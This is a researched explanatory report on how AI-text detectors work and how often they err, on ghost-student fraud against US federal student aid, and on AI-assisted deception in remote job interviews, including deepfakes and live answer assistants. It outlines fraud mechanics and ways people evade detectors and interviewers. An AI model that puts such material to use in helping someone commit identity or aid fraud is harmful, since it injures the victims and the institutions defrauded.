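### What AI-text detectors compute

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model reads it from the beginning and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The detector averages the logarithms of these probabilities:

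average log-likelihood = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first word, and so on up to the *n*th (in practice, models use chunks of words). Models tend to choose probable words, so a high average suggests AI writing. "Perplexity" is the same measure reversed, so surprising text scores higher. "Burstiness" is how much the surprise varies across the text, and it tends to be higher in human writing. Newer versions compare the probabilities from two models.

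Other detectors are classifiers, which learn from examples to distinguish human text from AI text. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), the company Pangram trains its detector on human texts paired with closely matching AI texts. The paper also describes GPTZero as a classifier, but the research group Epoch AI says GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness.

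Either kind of detector produces a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a text is classed as AI-written. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts above the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of AI texts above it. A lower threshold catches more AI writing but also flags more honest writers. Unlike a plagiarism checker, a detector can't show a matching source, so an accused student has no specific evidence to answer.

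### Error rates in independent tests

Commercial detectors now rarely flag human writing in tests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three of them with an open-source tool. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing more AI text. A University of Chicago summary of the study, published by BFI in 2025 under the same title, gives a false-positive rate of up to 78% for open-source detection. A college that uses a free detector to save money may therefore wrongly accuse far more applicants.

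Later tests used newer models and different kinds of writing. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages by 99 well-known writers and on text from leading AI models. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts and on rewrites of them by 23 versions of language models. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) also used abstracts. A fourth test, the only one on admissions writing, used essays from before ChatGPT that Isley and colleagues had collected.

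| Test | Human text | Human text flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 495 passages from before 2022 | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0%, Originality.ai 4% | 0–1% with a plain prompt, 10–18% when imitating a writer's style |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts, 2009–2018 | Pangram 0.02% | Pangram 6.5–79.8%, depending on the model |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–2015 | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0% | For newly written abstracts, Pangram about 3%, GPTZero 16% |
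| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | GPTZero 0.1–0.3%, Pangram 0.1% or less | Not measured |

Even with no errors in 495 passages, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.6%.

The share of AI text that detectors miss varies much more than the share of human text they flag. Pangram missed 6.5% of abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest in the set. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors only on a company's earlier models and set them to flag 1% of human abstracts. One of these detectors caught more than 99% of the rewrites by one Meta model but only 3.8% of those by its successor, Muse-Glimmer. The drops came with the biggest changes in vocabulary, so a detector can work for several releases and then fail suddenly. A college that tests its detector in the summer may therefore have an outdated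 result by the winter deadline.

Combining detectors can catch more AI-written text, but it can also flag more human writing by mistake. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each model, and flagged any abstract that set off at least one. This caught nearly all the AI rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts, although each detector alone was set to flag 1%.

Software that disguises AI-written text gets past today's commercial detectors most of the time, so a detector mainly catches people who make no effort to hide their use of AI.

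### Writers in a second language

In a well-known 2023 study, Liang and colleagues tested seven AI detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL English test. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), one detector flagged nearly 98% of these essays, while detectors rarely flagged essays by native speakers. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable, and the older detectors treated predictable text as AI-generated.

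That finding applies to the detectors of 2023. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, replied that its detector made significantly more errors on second-language writing only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Isley and colleagues studied admissions essays, the closest match to the case considered here, and found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or applicants who had taken an English test, more often than others.

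Free detectors can still be very inaccurate. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that second-language authors wrote before ChatGPT. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Four detectors that rely on simple measures of predictability flagged nearly every manuscript, while Binoculars, which compares two models, flagged almost none. These four still flagged nearly all the manuscripts after professional editors had corrected them, which suggests that the detectors' thresholds were wrong for academic prose in general and not only for second-language English. Editing raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, so paying a native speaker for help does not reliably protect a writer from being flagged.

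Detectors are still weak on short answers, which scholarship forms often ask for. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) finds that one threshold produces very different false-positive rates on different kinds of text, and recommends against basing a decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone. It did not test second-language writers, but concludes that any such group needs its own threshold and test. The evidence that detectors make more mistakes on autistic people's writing is still anecdotal.

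### Counting the honest applicants flagged

Even a 1% false-positive rate can matter, depending on how many applicants used AI. The table shows hypothetical pools of 10,000 applicants who each submit one essay, screened by a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays.

| Applicants who used AI | False-positive rate | AI users flagged | Honest applicants flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
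|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1% | 3,200 | 60 | 2% |
| 500 | 1% | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 400 | 10 | 2% |
| 500 | 12% | 400 | 1,140 | 74% |

The detector in the second row is as accurate as in the first, but nearly one in five of the people the college would question are honest. The last row uses roughly the false-positive rate of the 23 detectors run together.

An honest applicant is more likely to be wrongly flagged when they submit several essays. If the errors in the second row were independent and each applicant sent five essays, about 466 honest applicants would have at least one flagged, compared with 95 if each sent one. The real applications from 2022, whose deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, showed a similar pattern. Pangram labeled 2.8% of essays "AI" or "mixed", but 11.9% of applicants had at least one such essay.

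An average false-positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,500 honest applicants write in a second language and have a false-positive rate of 5%, while the rest have a rate of 0.5%. The college would flag about 93 honest people, nearly the same as before, but 50 of them would be second-language writers.

### Rules and other responses

Most applicants to the master's programme submitted AI-written essays despite the signed statement. The office did not systematically check for violations, so this is evidence about an unenforced rule. After seeing the researchers' early results, the programme overhauled its admissions process in the 2025 cycle. Isley and colleagues did not study admission decisions from that cycle, so it is unclear whether the new process works better.

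A narrower rule that permits AI for polishing but not for writing is fairer to second-language applicants. It is harder to enforce because detectors respond to a model's wording, which polishing also introduces. Karr and colleagues had a model improve the prose of real abstracts without access to the articles. GPTZero flagged 38% to 49% of the results, and Pangram flagged 64% to 80%. A college that treated these flags as misconduct would punish many applicants who had followed the rule. Karr and colleagues suggest looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation of the work.

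Disclosure rules avoid the need for a detector but rely on applicants to volunteer information that may count against them. Admissions officers in the experiment marked down essays they believed were AI-written, and the recruiters in *Labor market signals* valued good human-written letters more once they knew applicants were using models. Applicants who disclose can therefore expect a penalty they would have a fair chance of avoiding by keeping quiet. For disclosure rules to work, a college would have to promise not to mark down honest disclosure and keep that promise.

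Supervised writing would again make strong essays harder for weak writers to produce than for good ones, because a weak writer alone in a test room can't write a strong essay in an hour. But it would measure writing under time pressure and could not confirm that the events described took place. It would also burden applicants who live far from a test centre.

A follow-up interview about the essay tests the experience more directly. Somebody who spent a year caring for a grandfather can answer questions about it without preparation, while somebody who invented the year has to learn a story. The interview therefore takes less effort for the honest applicant, as Spence's theory requires. An applicant who used a model only to correct her English would pass, as many colleges would want. The honest applicant's advantage shrinks on a video call if applicants can read a model's answers off a screen,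 and a recorded statement with questions known in advance lets anybody rehearse a script.

A college can also stop scoring essays and rely on grades, tests and references. The Freelancer.com simulation gives a rough idea of the effect. When it removed the written part altogether, employers hired fewer of the most able people. Colleges have much better records than those employers did, so the effect would probably be smaller for them. Applicants whose records understate their ability, such as a student whose grades fell during a parent's illness, have the most to lose.

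### Applicants who had help and applicants who do not exist

A detector for model-written text analyzes only an essay's wording, not the applicant's identity. It can flag a real student, with a transcript and referees, who used a model on her essay, and pass a fraudster who wrote an essay himself in the name of an invented person.

Even when every fraudster uses a model, a flag is weak evidence about whether the applicant exists. Suppose 10,000 real people apply and the detector flags 56% of them, the share in the master's programme in 2025. Another 100 applicants are invented, and the detector flags 90 of them. Then 90 of the 5,690 flagged applications, or 1.6%, are from invented people, compared with 1% of all applications. A college that investigated every flag for identity fraud would question more than 60 real applicants for each invented one.

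The master's programme also asked for transcripts and three letters of recommendation, which a college can verify by calling the registrar or professor named as their source. A college would learn more about whether an applicant exists from one such call than from any analysis of the essay. Many community colleges admit almost anyone who fills in a form, without asking for an essay or references.

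## Fake students and US student aid

Open admission suits people who left school long ago and have no teacher to write them a reference. In the US, it also gives students a route to federal grants and loans, which they can apply for through the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA). A ghost student is a stolen or synthetic identity enrolled at a college to collect that aid. The Education Department's inspector general defines the term in *Ghost Students* and mentions that scammers also use bots to get such identities accepted.

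### From stolen details to a refund

Fraudsters first obtain personal details. Blake (2026), in *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam*, lists a person's name, Social Security number, birth date, address, telephone number and high school, sometimes bought on the dark web. According to TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026), the usual targets are people who went straight to work after finishing high school. The Education Department has no college record to compare with their applications. No college or agency can check anything at this stage, and the fraudsters hardly need AI because the data are already for sale.

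The fraudster then opens a federal student aid account in the victim's name and files a FAFSA. The department can compare the name, number and birth date with Social Security records. A match shows only that such a person exists, because the thief enters the same details the victim would. The comparison has sometimes missed even applications in dead people's names. The U.S. Department of Education (2025) announced that it had found nearly $90 million in fraudulent payments, including more than $30 million to people who had died. AI and simpler automation mainly make the fraud faster. Blake reports that software can submit an application within seconds, while a person might have needed 20 to 30 minutes.

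Some families did have to answer questions drawn from records. The 2024–25 FAFSA required many parents to open their own accounts, including parents without a Social Security number, whom the department tried to verify with questions from TransUnion. An immigrant who has never borrowed money in the US may have no credit file for TransUnion to draw questions from. Honest parents in that position could not pass, so they had to send in identity documents and wait, which delayed their children's applications. A ghost student with a stolen Social Security number matched the government's records and was not asked the questions.

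Next the fraudster applies to a college. At open-admission colleges, staff see little more than a form, so they can check only whether the details look plausible and whether other applicants have used the same ones. This is a weak test of identity, and software can fill in the form as easily as it can the FAFSA.

Once enrolled, a ghost student has to look like a real one. Federal Student Aid's *Best Practices for Institutions to Prevent FAFSA Fraud* (2026), from the Education Department office that runs the aid programmes, gives examples of colleges that tie payment to attendance. At Nevada State University, teaching staff verify attendance and the cashier's office checks for signs of fraud before it issues refunds. Classroom attendance shows that a person came, but attendance in an online course may mean only a login and a few paragraphs on a discussion board, which a language model can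 write. Colin McDonald, the assistant attorney general who leads the Justice Department's fraud enforcement, said of such cases, "It looks like the ghost student is actually completing the class."

In an invented example, 95% of real students and 20% of ghosts hand in some work in the first ten days. Handing in work then multiplies the odds that a student is real by 4.75. If a language model does the homework for 90% of the ghosts, that multiplier falls to about 1.06.

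The government pays the aid to the college, which deducts tuition and fees and refunds the rest to the student. Colleges with lower tuition therefore refund more of the aid. When the student is fake, the refund goes to an account the fraudsters control. The Justice Department believes that dozens of Americans opened accounts to serve as money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on. Colleges can verify the student's identity before paying the refund, as Empire State University does with refund cheques. AI seems to add little at this stage, because the fraud needs real people with bank accounts.

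A fake student may then disappear or stay enrolled. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a report from the Nairobi broadcaster Capital FM, investigators found that fraudsters sometimes kept fake students enrolled for several semesters and submitted fraudulent coursework to keep the payments coming.

The debt stays with the person whose name is on the loan. Around the end of 2025, an investigator told Tony Rice, a 33-year-old cybersecurity professional in Beloit, Wisconsin, that somebody had enrolled him in college. The fraudster had applied for about $10,000 in his name, which Rice had to repay or get removed from his record. He told reporters for ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026) that the loan had started in December and that missed payments would be affecting his credit by February. Other victims can spend months on the phone trying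 to get such loans removed, according to NewsNation's *‘Ghost students’ scam targeting federal student loans*.

### California's applications

California's 116 community colleges identified 31.4% of their applications in 2024 as fraudulent, a figure Blake takes from ABC News. The Associated Press counted 1.2 million fraudulent applications and 223,000 suspected fake enrolments in the same system. The 31.4% and 1.2 million figures are consistent if the colleges received about 3.8 million applications.

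The 31.4% is the share of applications that colleges judged fraudulent, so it can include real applicants flagged by mistake and leaves out fake ones they missed. The "nearly a third" in ABC News' *Feds charge 5 people as part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (2026) is a share of applicants instead. The two measures can differ because one person with a list of stolen names can submit thousands of applications.

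About 19% of the fraudulent applications led to a suspected fraudulent enrolment, and far fewer led to a payment. Blake puts the loss at roughly $3 million in state funds and $10 million in federal funds. If each successful fake student collected about $2,000, close to the average refund in a later Virginia prosecution, then about 6,500 were paid, or about five for every thousand fraudulent applications.

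College staff still had to sort through the other 995, and the ghosts that enrolled took places in classes that real students needed. Blake quotes a financial adviser who describes students shut out of full classes "because *fake* students grabbed the seats".

### Operation Ghostbusters

The inspector general's office found the wider fraud by analyzing student aid data in bulk, and referred its findings to the FBI's office in Richmond, Virginia. Theophani Stamos, a senior federal prosecutor there, said that data analysis had "identified unusual, suspicious patterns of behavior". This method can work even when no single application looks wrong, because investigators can compare thousands of accounts.

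On 29 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the first charges in what it called Operation Ghostbusters. The department accused five people in Nebraska, Virginia and New Jersey of conspiring with foreign nationals to take a combined $2.9 million in student aid, in apparently unrelated schemes. It also announced the seizure of more than $750,000 in cryptocurrency linked to a network of Kenyan nationals. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

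In the Virginia case, prosecutors allege that the defendant, a Kenyan national, received about $1.44 million in more than 700 refund deposits and moved at least $1.3 million of it through accounts in the US and Kenya. In the New Jersey case, prosecutors allege that three people took in more than $1 million, kept a share and sent the rest to associates in Kenya linked to a purported safari company.

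The Nebraska defendant, a 23-year-old nursing assistant, has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say he kept 30% of the proceeds and sent the rest to Kenya. According to court records, authorities learned of him from his roommate, not from an identity check. The roommate reported him in April 2026 after the defendant allegedly tried to recruit him.

The investigation has grown since the October announcement, when it covered more than 40 cases in 26 FBI field offices. By mid-November Heith Janke, who heads the FBI's criminal division, counted 47 investigations. *Operation Ghostbusters* (McClallen, 2026) reports that in early December Kenyan police arrested five people over an alleged $1.8 million in stolen aid and seized more than 30 digital devices, three vehicles and $16,000 in cash. Njaaga's *Six to face money laundering charges* reports that Kenyan prosecutors have approved money-laundering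 charges against six suspects over 54.8 million shillings (about $420,000).

### What the money figures count

The published totals range from $2.9 million to more than $1 billion. They mostly measure different things, so a larger figure does not contradict a smaller one.

| Figure | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $2.9 million | Justice Department | Aid that the first five defendants allegedly conspired to take |
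| $32 million | FBI | Losses identified so far in similar schemes |
| Nearly $90 million | Education Department | Fraudulent payments it said in 2025 that it had found |
| Nearly $130 million | Justice Department | Money associated with 830,840 potentially fraudulent accounts |
| More than $200 million | Justice Department | Suspected value of the wider fraud |
| More than $350 million | Inspector general's office | Ghost student fraud investigated over five years |
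| More than $1 billion | Education Department | Aid it says it kept from fraudsters after January 2025 |

Officials have described the $130 million in two ways. In October, according to TechSpot, it was the amount that would be lost if all 830,000 potentially fraudulent accounts turned out to belong to ghost students, which makes it an upper limit for that group. In November, Janke told ABC News that the FBI knew of 830,000 fraudulent accounts that had been used to steal more than $130 million. Investigators may have learned more in the three weeks between the two statements, but the October wording is safer.

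The $130 million averages about $156 for each of the 830,840 suspect accounts, but payments in two known cases were much larger. Deposits in the Virginia case averaged about $2,060. In another case that TechSpot describes, somebody received more than $1 million through over 300 fake student accounts, or about $3,300 each. At those rates, $130 million would cover between 39,000 and 63,000 payments. Unless payments elsewhere were much smaller, more than nine in ten of the suspect accounts never received any money. Investigators recommended disabling all of them in September and October 2026, and some may have been opened for later use.

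In December 2025 the US Department of Education announced that new controls had stopped more than $1 billion in attempted theft since January. The announcement did not explain how the department calculated the figure, which makes it hard to interpret. In April 2026 the department estimated that its screening would save over $1 billion in the current year's applications. This second figure is easily confused with the first, but it is a forecast and covers a different period.

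The U.S. Department of Education's *Victories for American Taxpayers* (2026) claims that the department has prevented more than $171 million of fraud in California since summer 2025. That is 17 times the roughly $10 million in federal money that the state's community colleges lost in 2024, before the new identity checks existed. Some of the gap may reflect growth in fraud, and the $171 million presumably covers four-year colleges too. But a gap that wide suggests that the department counted the aid that suspicious applicants might have received. Only about five in a thousand fraudulent applications seem to have been paid under the old rules, so the government would probably never have paid out most of that money.

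### What AI added

Student aid fraud is older than language models. Five people received prison or other sentences for running a sham college campus in Columbus, Georgia, that took over $12 million in federal aid between 2010 and 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Individuals Sentenced in $12 Million Federal Financial Aid Fraud Scheme*. In another case from the same decade, investigators alleged that the organiser paid a writer and the people whose names he used to enrol, and obtained fake diplomas and transcripts from abroad.

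*How "Sharp Boys" in Nairobi Exploited America's Student Loan System* (Olage, 2026) describes an informal industry in Nairobi that had for years written coursework for students overseas. A criminal trade emerged beneath it, in which people known locally as "sharp boys" used stolen identities to pose as students and claim aid. A ring that could hire these writers did not need a language model to pass an introductory course.

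The fraud did not need a language model to fill in forms either. At 25 minutes each, California's 1.2 million fraudulent applications would have taken about 500,000 hours, or a year's work for some 250 people. The $13 million that the colleges lost comes to about $26 for each of those hours, before the cost of the stolen data. Fraudsters in a city with low wages could have made a profit filling in the forms by hand. Ordinary scripts were also filling in forms with names and birth dates long before ChatGPT.

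The larger change came when colleges moved courses online during the pandemic. Until then, a fake student at a community college usually needed someone to attend class in person. ABC News' investigation, carried by Good Morning America, describes the shift to remote learning as an opportunity for scammers, who then used AI to expand it. The experts it cites say that fraud grew almost overnight. Online courses let one person pose as many students, and a language model reduces the work involved.

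Prosecutors say that AI filled in applications, did coursework and in some cases created the appearance of a student attending online. Language models probably made the most difference to coursework. Essays and discussion posts have to respond to a particular question, so a script cannot write them, and a human writer has to be paid every week. A model can keep a fake student enrolled for another semester at almost no cost, so colleges that wait for a few assignments before paying out aid get weaker evidence that the student is real. Some of the "bots" in official accounts may be simple scripts, however. The Education Department said in a 2025 announcement that more than $40 million went to companies using bots disguised as students, which could mean either scripts or language models.

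AI therefore seems to have made an existing fraud cheaper and longer-lasting. Open admission, remote classes and an aid system that did not require identity documents from most applicants were enough for the fraud to start. A college that banned language models would still pay aid refunds to fake students.

### Identity checks since June 2025

In June 2025 the Education Department began requiring colleges to check the identity of roughly 125,000 first-time aid applicants enrolled for the summer term, Higher Ed Dive reported. Students had to show a government-issued document in person or on a video call, and the college had to keep a copy. The department also dropped a requirement for a "Statement of Educational Purpose", in which applicants promised to spend the money on education, according to *ED Announces Changes to V4 V5 Verification Requirements Effective Immediately* from NASFAA, the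 association of financial aid administrators. Dropping the statement mattered little because a fraudster could make that promise as easily as a student.

The rule shifted identity checks from facts an applicant knows to objects the applicant has. A thief who has bought a Social Security number does not usually have a driving licence with the right name and a matching face, though forged documents and generated faces can get past some checks. The department says that within a week it had identified almost 150,000 suspect identities in current forms and alerted colleges. It did not say how many of these turned out to be real people.

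The department had planned the rule as a stopgap until a permanent system arrived for the autumn term of 2025, but the system did not arrive until 26 April 2026. Since then, software from a financial services firm has assigned a risk level to every FAFSA as the student completes it. Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) describes what happens next.

| Risk level | What the applicant has to do | What happens at the college |
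|---|---|---|
| Low | Nothing more | Nothing |
| Moderate | Nothing more | The college receives a warning and may check identity itself |
| High | Show a government identity document and take a picture on a live camera | If the applicant fails or does not finish, the college receives a rejected form |
| Highest | Contact the college, since there is no online check | The college receives a rejected form |

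The department also ran the software once on the 2026–27 forms submitted before the launch and selected about 300,000 for colleges to verify. If the software breaks down, the form goes through with a note to the college, so a technical fault does not block honest or fraudulent applicants.

Colleges have added their own controls. Macomb Community College, in Michigan, can place a hold on an account that stops both registration and payment while staff review it. The University of Arizona reviews students who enrol at one institution after another, to see whether they enrolled only for the refund. Community colleges also buy software, such as LightLeap in California, that scores incoming applications for risk. Like the federal system, this software helps most when it can compare applications across colleges, because a fraud ring that submits ten fake applications to each of fifty colleges does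 not stand out at any of them.

Colleges have a strong reason to be strict. Federal Student Aid's *Real-Time FAFSA Fraud Detection and Identity Confirmation* (2026) states that a college must return aid paid to an ineligible student even if nobody had flagged the student and the college could not have known. A college that pays $3,000 to a fake student therefore loses $3,000. At a community college, that may be much more than the tuition lost by turning away a real student.

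The department does not let colleges simply refuse aid to a flagged student they have already admitted or enrolled. If the student asks, the college must offer an identity check in person, by video or by another approved method, and continue with the aid if the student passes. Colleges have no such obligation to flagged applicants they have not admitted.

### Honest students behind the flags

The department expects the vast majority of rejected forms to be fraudulent, and it tells colleges that they need not follow up on them unless the student gets in touch. This makes it hard to learn how many rejections are mistakes. A fake student will probably not respond to a rejection, but a real one may not either, and the two look the same in the records. For example, an eighteen-year-old who is the first in her family to apply may read "We have detected fraudulent activity on your FAFSA form" and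 conclude that college is not for her.

If one in twenty of the 300,000 forms selected in spring 2026 belonged to a real student, 15,000 people would have had to prove their identity to a college before they could receive aid. That share is invented, and the true one could be much higher or lower. The department could estimate it by taking a random sample of rejected forms and contacting the named people at addresses and phone numbers from another source, since the contact details on a fraudulent form may lead back to the fraudster. Without something like this, neither the department nor anyone else can know how often real students pass its check.

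The online check is also harder for some honest applicants. It works only on a phone or tablet, and applicants cannot pause it. They are allowed to borrow a device, such as a parent's phone or a school counsellor's tablet, but this helps students with involved families more than those without. Students in prison are not exempt, although colleges can use special procedures to identify them. Young people who are homeless and living apart from their parents may have trouble getting the documents, a problem that SchoolHouse Connection's *Helping Students Navigate FAFSA Identity Verification* (2025) raised before the system began.

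Colleges that ask for more documents add to that trouble. In its extra reviews, the University of Maryland Global Campus may ask for a photo identity document, a live selfie, a notarised form, proof of address, a birth certificate and a signed Social Security card. These requests are useful because a fraudster with only bought data would struggle to produce everything, but so would somebody who left home in a hurry.

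Colleges' rules about unusual enrolment patterns create a similar problem. A student who works nights, or whose child is often ill, may have the same record as a ghost student who enrols, collects a refund, earns no credits and then enrols at another college. Montgomery County Community College in Pennsylvania asks students flagged for such patterns to fill in a form and send transcripts or grade reports from their earlier colleges, which at least gives them a chance to explain.

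### Credit, blame and a bill in Congress

The Trump administration blames the Biden administration for the fraud. In its announcements, the Education Department says that the Biden administration removed safeguards during the pandemic and required fewer than 1% of students to verify their identity. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and helps lead a White House task force on fraud, said that "the Biden administration did nothing about this", according to The College Fix's *Secretary of Education Linda McMahon hailed as ‘anti-fraud warrior’*.

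This is partly true. California's 31.4% figure is from 2024, and if the department's 1% is right, a fake student in that period was unlikely to have to show a document. But "nothing" is an overstatement. The $350 million in fraud that the inspector general investigated covers five years, including most of Biden's term, and the sham campus in Georgia operated for years under both Barack Obama and Donald Trump. The department itself dates the problem to the pandemic, when colleges moved their courses online.

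The new administration's checks have not stopped the fraud either. Prosecutors allege that the Nebraska defendant obtained aid between November 2025 and May 2026, so the alleged scheme began five months after the document rule did. Rice's loan dates from the same winter. Either the rule did not cover those applications or somebody got past it. The first explanation is possible because the department has described the rule both as covering "certain first-time" applicants and as covering each newly enrolled student. NewsNation reports that cuts to the federal government may hinder work against the fraud, while the department says that it is hiring a new team for it.

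The administration can fairly claim credit for asking for documents on a large scale and for screening every form. The screening became available only in April 2026, so the cases charged in October are little evidence of whether it works. A fall in fraudulent refunds for 2026–27 compared with earlier years, counted by the same method, would be a useful sign that it does.

Congress may make the checks permanent. Representative Burgess Owens of Utah introduced the No Aid for Ghost Students Act, which passed the House 249 to 172 on 10 June 2026. Congress was still considering it at the end of November. The bill would require the Education Department to screen every FAFSA for reasonable suspicion of identity fraud and to notify the applicant and the colleges listed on the form. The college would then have to verify a flagged applicant in person or by live video before paying any federal aid.

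The bill, as Blake describes it, would apparently require a member of staff to see each flagged applicant. That would be stricter than the present system, in which a high-risk applicant can clear the flag alone with a phone and an identity document. An automated face check can process 300,000 people without much trouble, but 300,000 ten-minute video calls would take college staff 50,000 hours. The bill would restore human contact that online courses had removed, and colleges would have to find the staff to provide it.

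## Job interviews by video

Many employers already put each job applicant on a live video call with a member of staff, as the bill would make colleges do with flagged students. An employer has more to find out than a college would. It wants to know that the applicant is the person named on the résumé, that the skills and experience are the applicant's own, and that the same person will do the work.

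### Four kinds of hiring fraud

Surveys and news reports often count four different deceptions together.

| Deception | False claim | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| An invented applicant with a synthetic identity and a made-up career | Identity | The person on the call has the skills |
| An applicant using a real person's stolen identity | Identity | The named person exists and has a clean record |
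| A stand-in who interviews for someone else | Ownership of the answers | The applicant exists and has genuine documents |
| A real applicant who reads out a model's answers | Ownership of the answers | The applicant is who they say they are |

A check that catches one of these deceptions can miss the others. Inspecting a passport may expose a stolen identity, but not an applicant who shows their own valid passport and reads answers off a screen. A stand-in also gets through if the real applicant shows the passport at the start and nobody compares its photo with the face in the interview. A test of whether the applicant is human would catch none of the four, because each involves a real person.

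Video interviews can also fail to establish uniqueness. Morse (2025), in *Job applicants are using deepfake AI to trick recruiters*, reports that some applicants disguise their faces simply to hold several jobs at once.

### What interviewers ask

Most interviews start with the applicant's career history. A former employer could confirm the answers, but during the call the interviewer can only judge whether they are plausible. Applicants who had never done the work used to run out of details quickly. A language model can now supply those details. In a report on misuse, Anthropic (2025) described how North Korean workers had used its Claude models to write career stories with matching project histories.

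Interviewers also ask about specific memories, with questions such as "Tell me about a time when you disagreed with a manager". A specific event used to be harder to make up on the spot than a general opinion. But interviewers have no record to check the answer against, and models write convincingly about human experience, as the Turing test judges found. In one of Anthropic's simulated examples of the workers' requests, the worker asks for help describing a hard situation and how to handle it.

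Technical problems used to be the best evidence of skill on a call. They have right answers, so someone who could not program failed, and the interviewer didn't have to judge whether a story was true. They are now among the easiest questions to pass with AI help. In *State of AI Interview Cheating in 2026* (2026), Vijayvergiya, a co-founder of Fabric, which sells automated interviews, advises employers to drop standard coding puzzles for this reason.

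Questions about local knowledge test whether the applicant lives where they say. The FBI advised employers to ask them in 2025, according to Lundin (2026), in *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates*, an article for the New York State Bar Association. Anthropic's examples include a person who asked Claude which country a particular university is in. That person would have failed such questions without a model, but a model can name the cafés near most city offices. The view from a window is harder to fake, but asking applicants to show it intrudes on the homes of honest ones. An honest applicant who moved to the area last month may also do badly on the questions about local knowledge.

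### When a model listens to the interview

Live answer assistants transcribe the interviewer's question, send it to a language model and show the reply on the applicant's screen, hidden from screen sharing. Other applicants leave a phone beside the computer with a chatbot in voice mode. In Fabric's data, live answer assistants made up 45% of suspected cheating, voice mode 34%, switching to another window or screen 18%, and help from another person 3%. Flanagan (2026), in *Fabric’s Cheating Data Argues Against the Interview It Sells*, points out that most monitoring tools were built to catch only window or screen switching, so they would miss the other 82%.

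The assistant also hears follow-up questions and can answer them, but the applicant has to defend an answer they may not understand. If an applicant reads out a good reason for choosing one database over another, the interviewer can ask what would have gone wrong with the other one, and what the applicant would change if the budget halved. Someone who made the decision can talk about it in any order, while someone reading has to wait for the assistant's reply to each question. Flanagan argues that a scripted answer rarely holds up under a second question from a person who is really listening.

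That is plausible, but Flanagan bases it on his company's work with hiring teams and gives no pass rates. Vijayvergiya suggests a related trick, asking about a technology that doesn't exist to see whether the applicant describes it. Newer models are less likely to invent a description, and a nervous but honest applicant may bluff.

Timing is another clue. Vijayvergiya says that assistants delay every answer by three to five seconds, however easy the question, whereas people answer easy questions faster. The same clue weakened in call centres as speech software got faster, and it will probably weaken here. An applicant can also fill the delay by repeating the question, as one did in a case below.

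The most reliable questions have answers the interviewer can check outside the video call. An interviewer can ask who reviewed the applicant's work at their last company and then phone that person through the company's switchboard. The switchboard will not be able to connect the interviewer to a colleague invented by a model.

### Fake names and faces

Recruiters at Pindrop, the voice-authentication company, had noticed odd noises in remote interviews. The company then advertised for a senior back-end developer and ran its own software on the applicants. About 100 of the 827 applications, roughly one in eight, came from fake identities, according to Morse. Pindrop sells this kind of detection software. Its figure comes from one advert for a programming job, so it is weak evidence about applicants for jobs in hospitals or shops. The figure also covers all applications with fake identities,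 and only some of those applicants would have used a false face on camera.

One applicant, whom Pindrop calls "Ivan X", reached a video interview. His expressions did not match his words, and he paused unnaturally after an unexpected technical question. Eight days later he applied again through a different recruiter, with the same name and credentials. Pindrop interviewed him a second time to learn more, and he looked like a different person. He dropped the call, and when he rejoined, the deepfake had improved. The most useful evidence came from comparing the two calls, which a company would have missed if each recruiter had seen him only once.

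Pindrop has kept interviewing fake applicants to test its technology, and its chief executive told Computer Weekly that the company had traced some of their connections to North Korea.

Dawid Moczadło, who co-founded the security company Vidoc Security Lab, posted a video of a similar interview. The sound and picture did not quite match, and the shading on the applicant's skin changed as he moved. Moczadło asked him to hold a hand in front of his face, expecting this to break the filter. *How a failed job interview reveals a troubling new trend* (Morse, 2025) reports that the applicant ignored the request twice and Moczadło ended the call. The refusal was evidence of deception because an honest applicant could have complied in a second. The test is becoming less reliable as face-swapping software gets better at handling hands, and it cannot catch a stand-in who shows his own face or an applicant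 who reads out answers.

In January 2026 Jason Rebholz, who runs the AI security start-up Evoke Security, nearly continued the hiring process with a fake applicant. A stranger on LinkedIn recommended a security researcher called Kenta and pressed Rebholz to reply quickly. IT Brew's *An AI security company’s tango with a deepfake applicant* (2026) describes the interview. Kenta left his camera off for 30 to 45 seconds, then appeared in front of a virtual background with a face that looked too soft. He took over the conversation with his own questions about the role, and he laughed when Rebholz asked him to go through his career history.

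Rebholz sent a recording to Moveris, a deepfake detection company, which put the chance of face-swapping at 95%. ThaiCERT's *AI Security Startup CEO Shares Near-Miss With Deepfake Job Applicant* (2026) adds that Kenta repeated questions and gave answers that closely followed Rebholz's public posts, which suggests that a model was drafting them. Interviewers who have published their opinions may find such answers especially persuasive.

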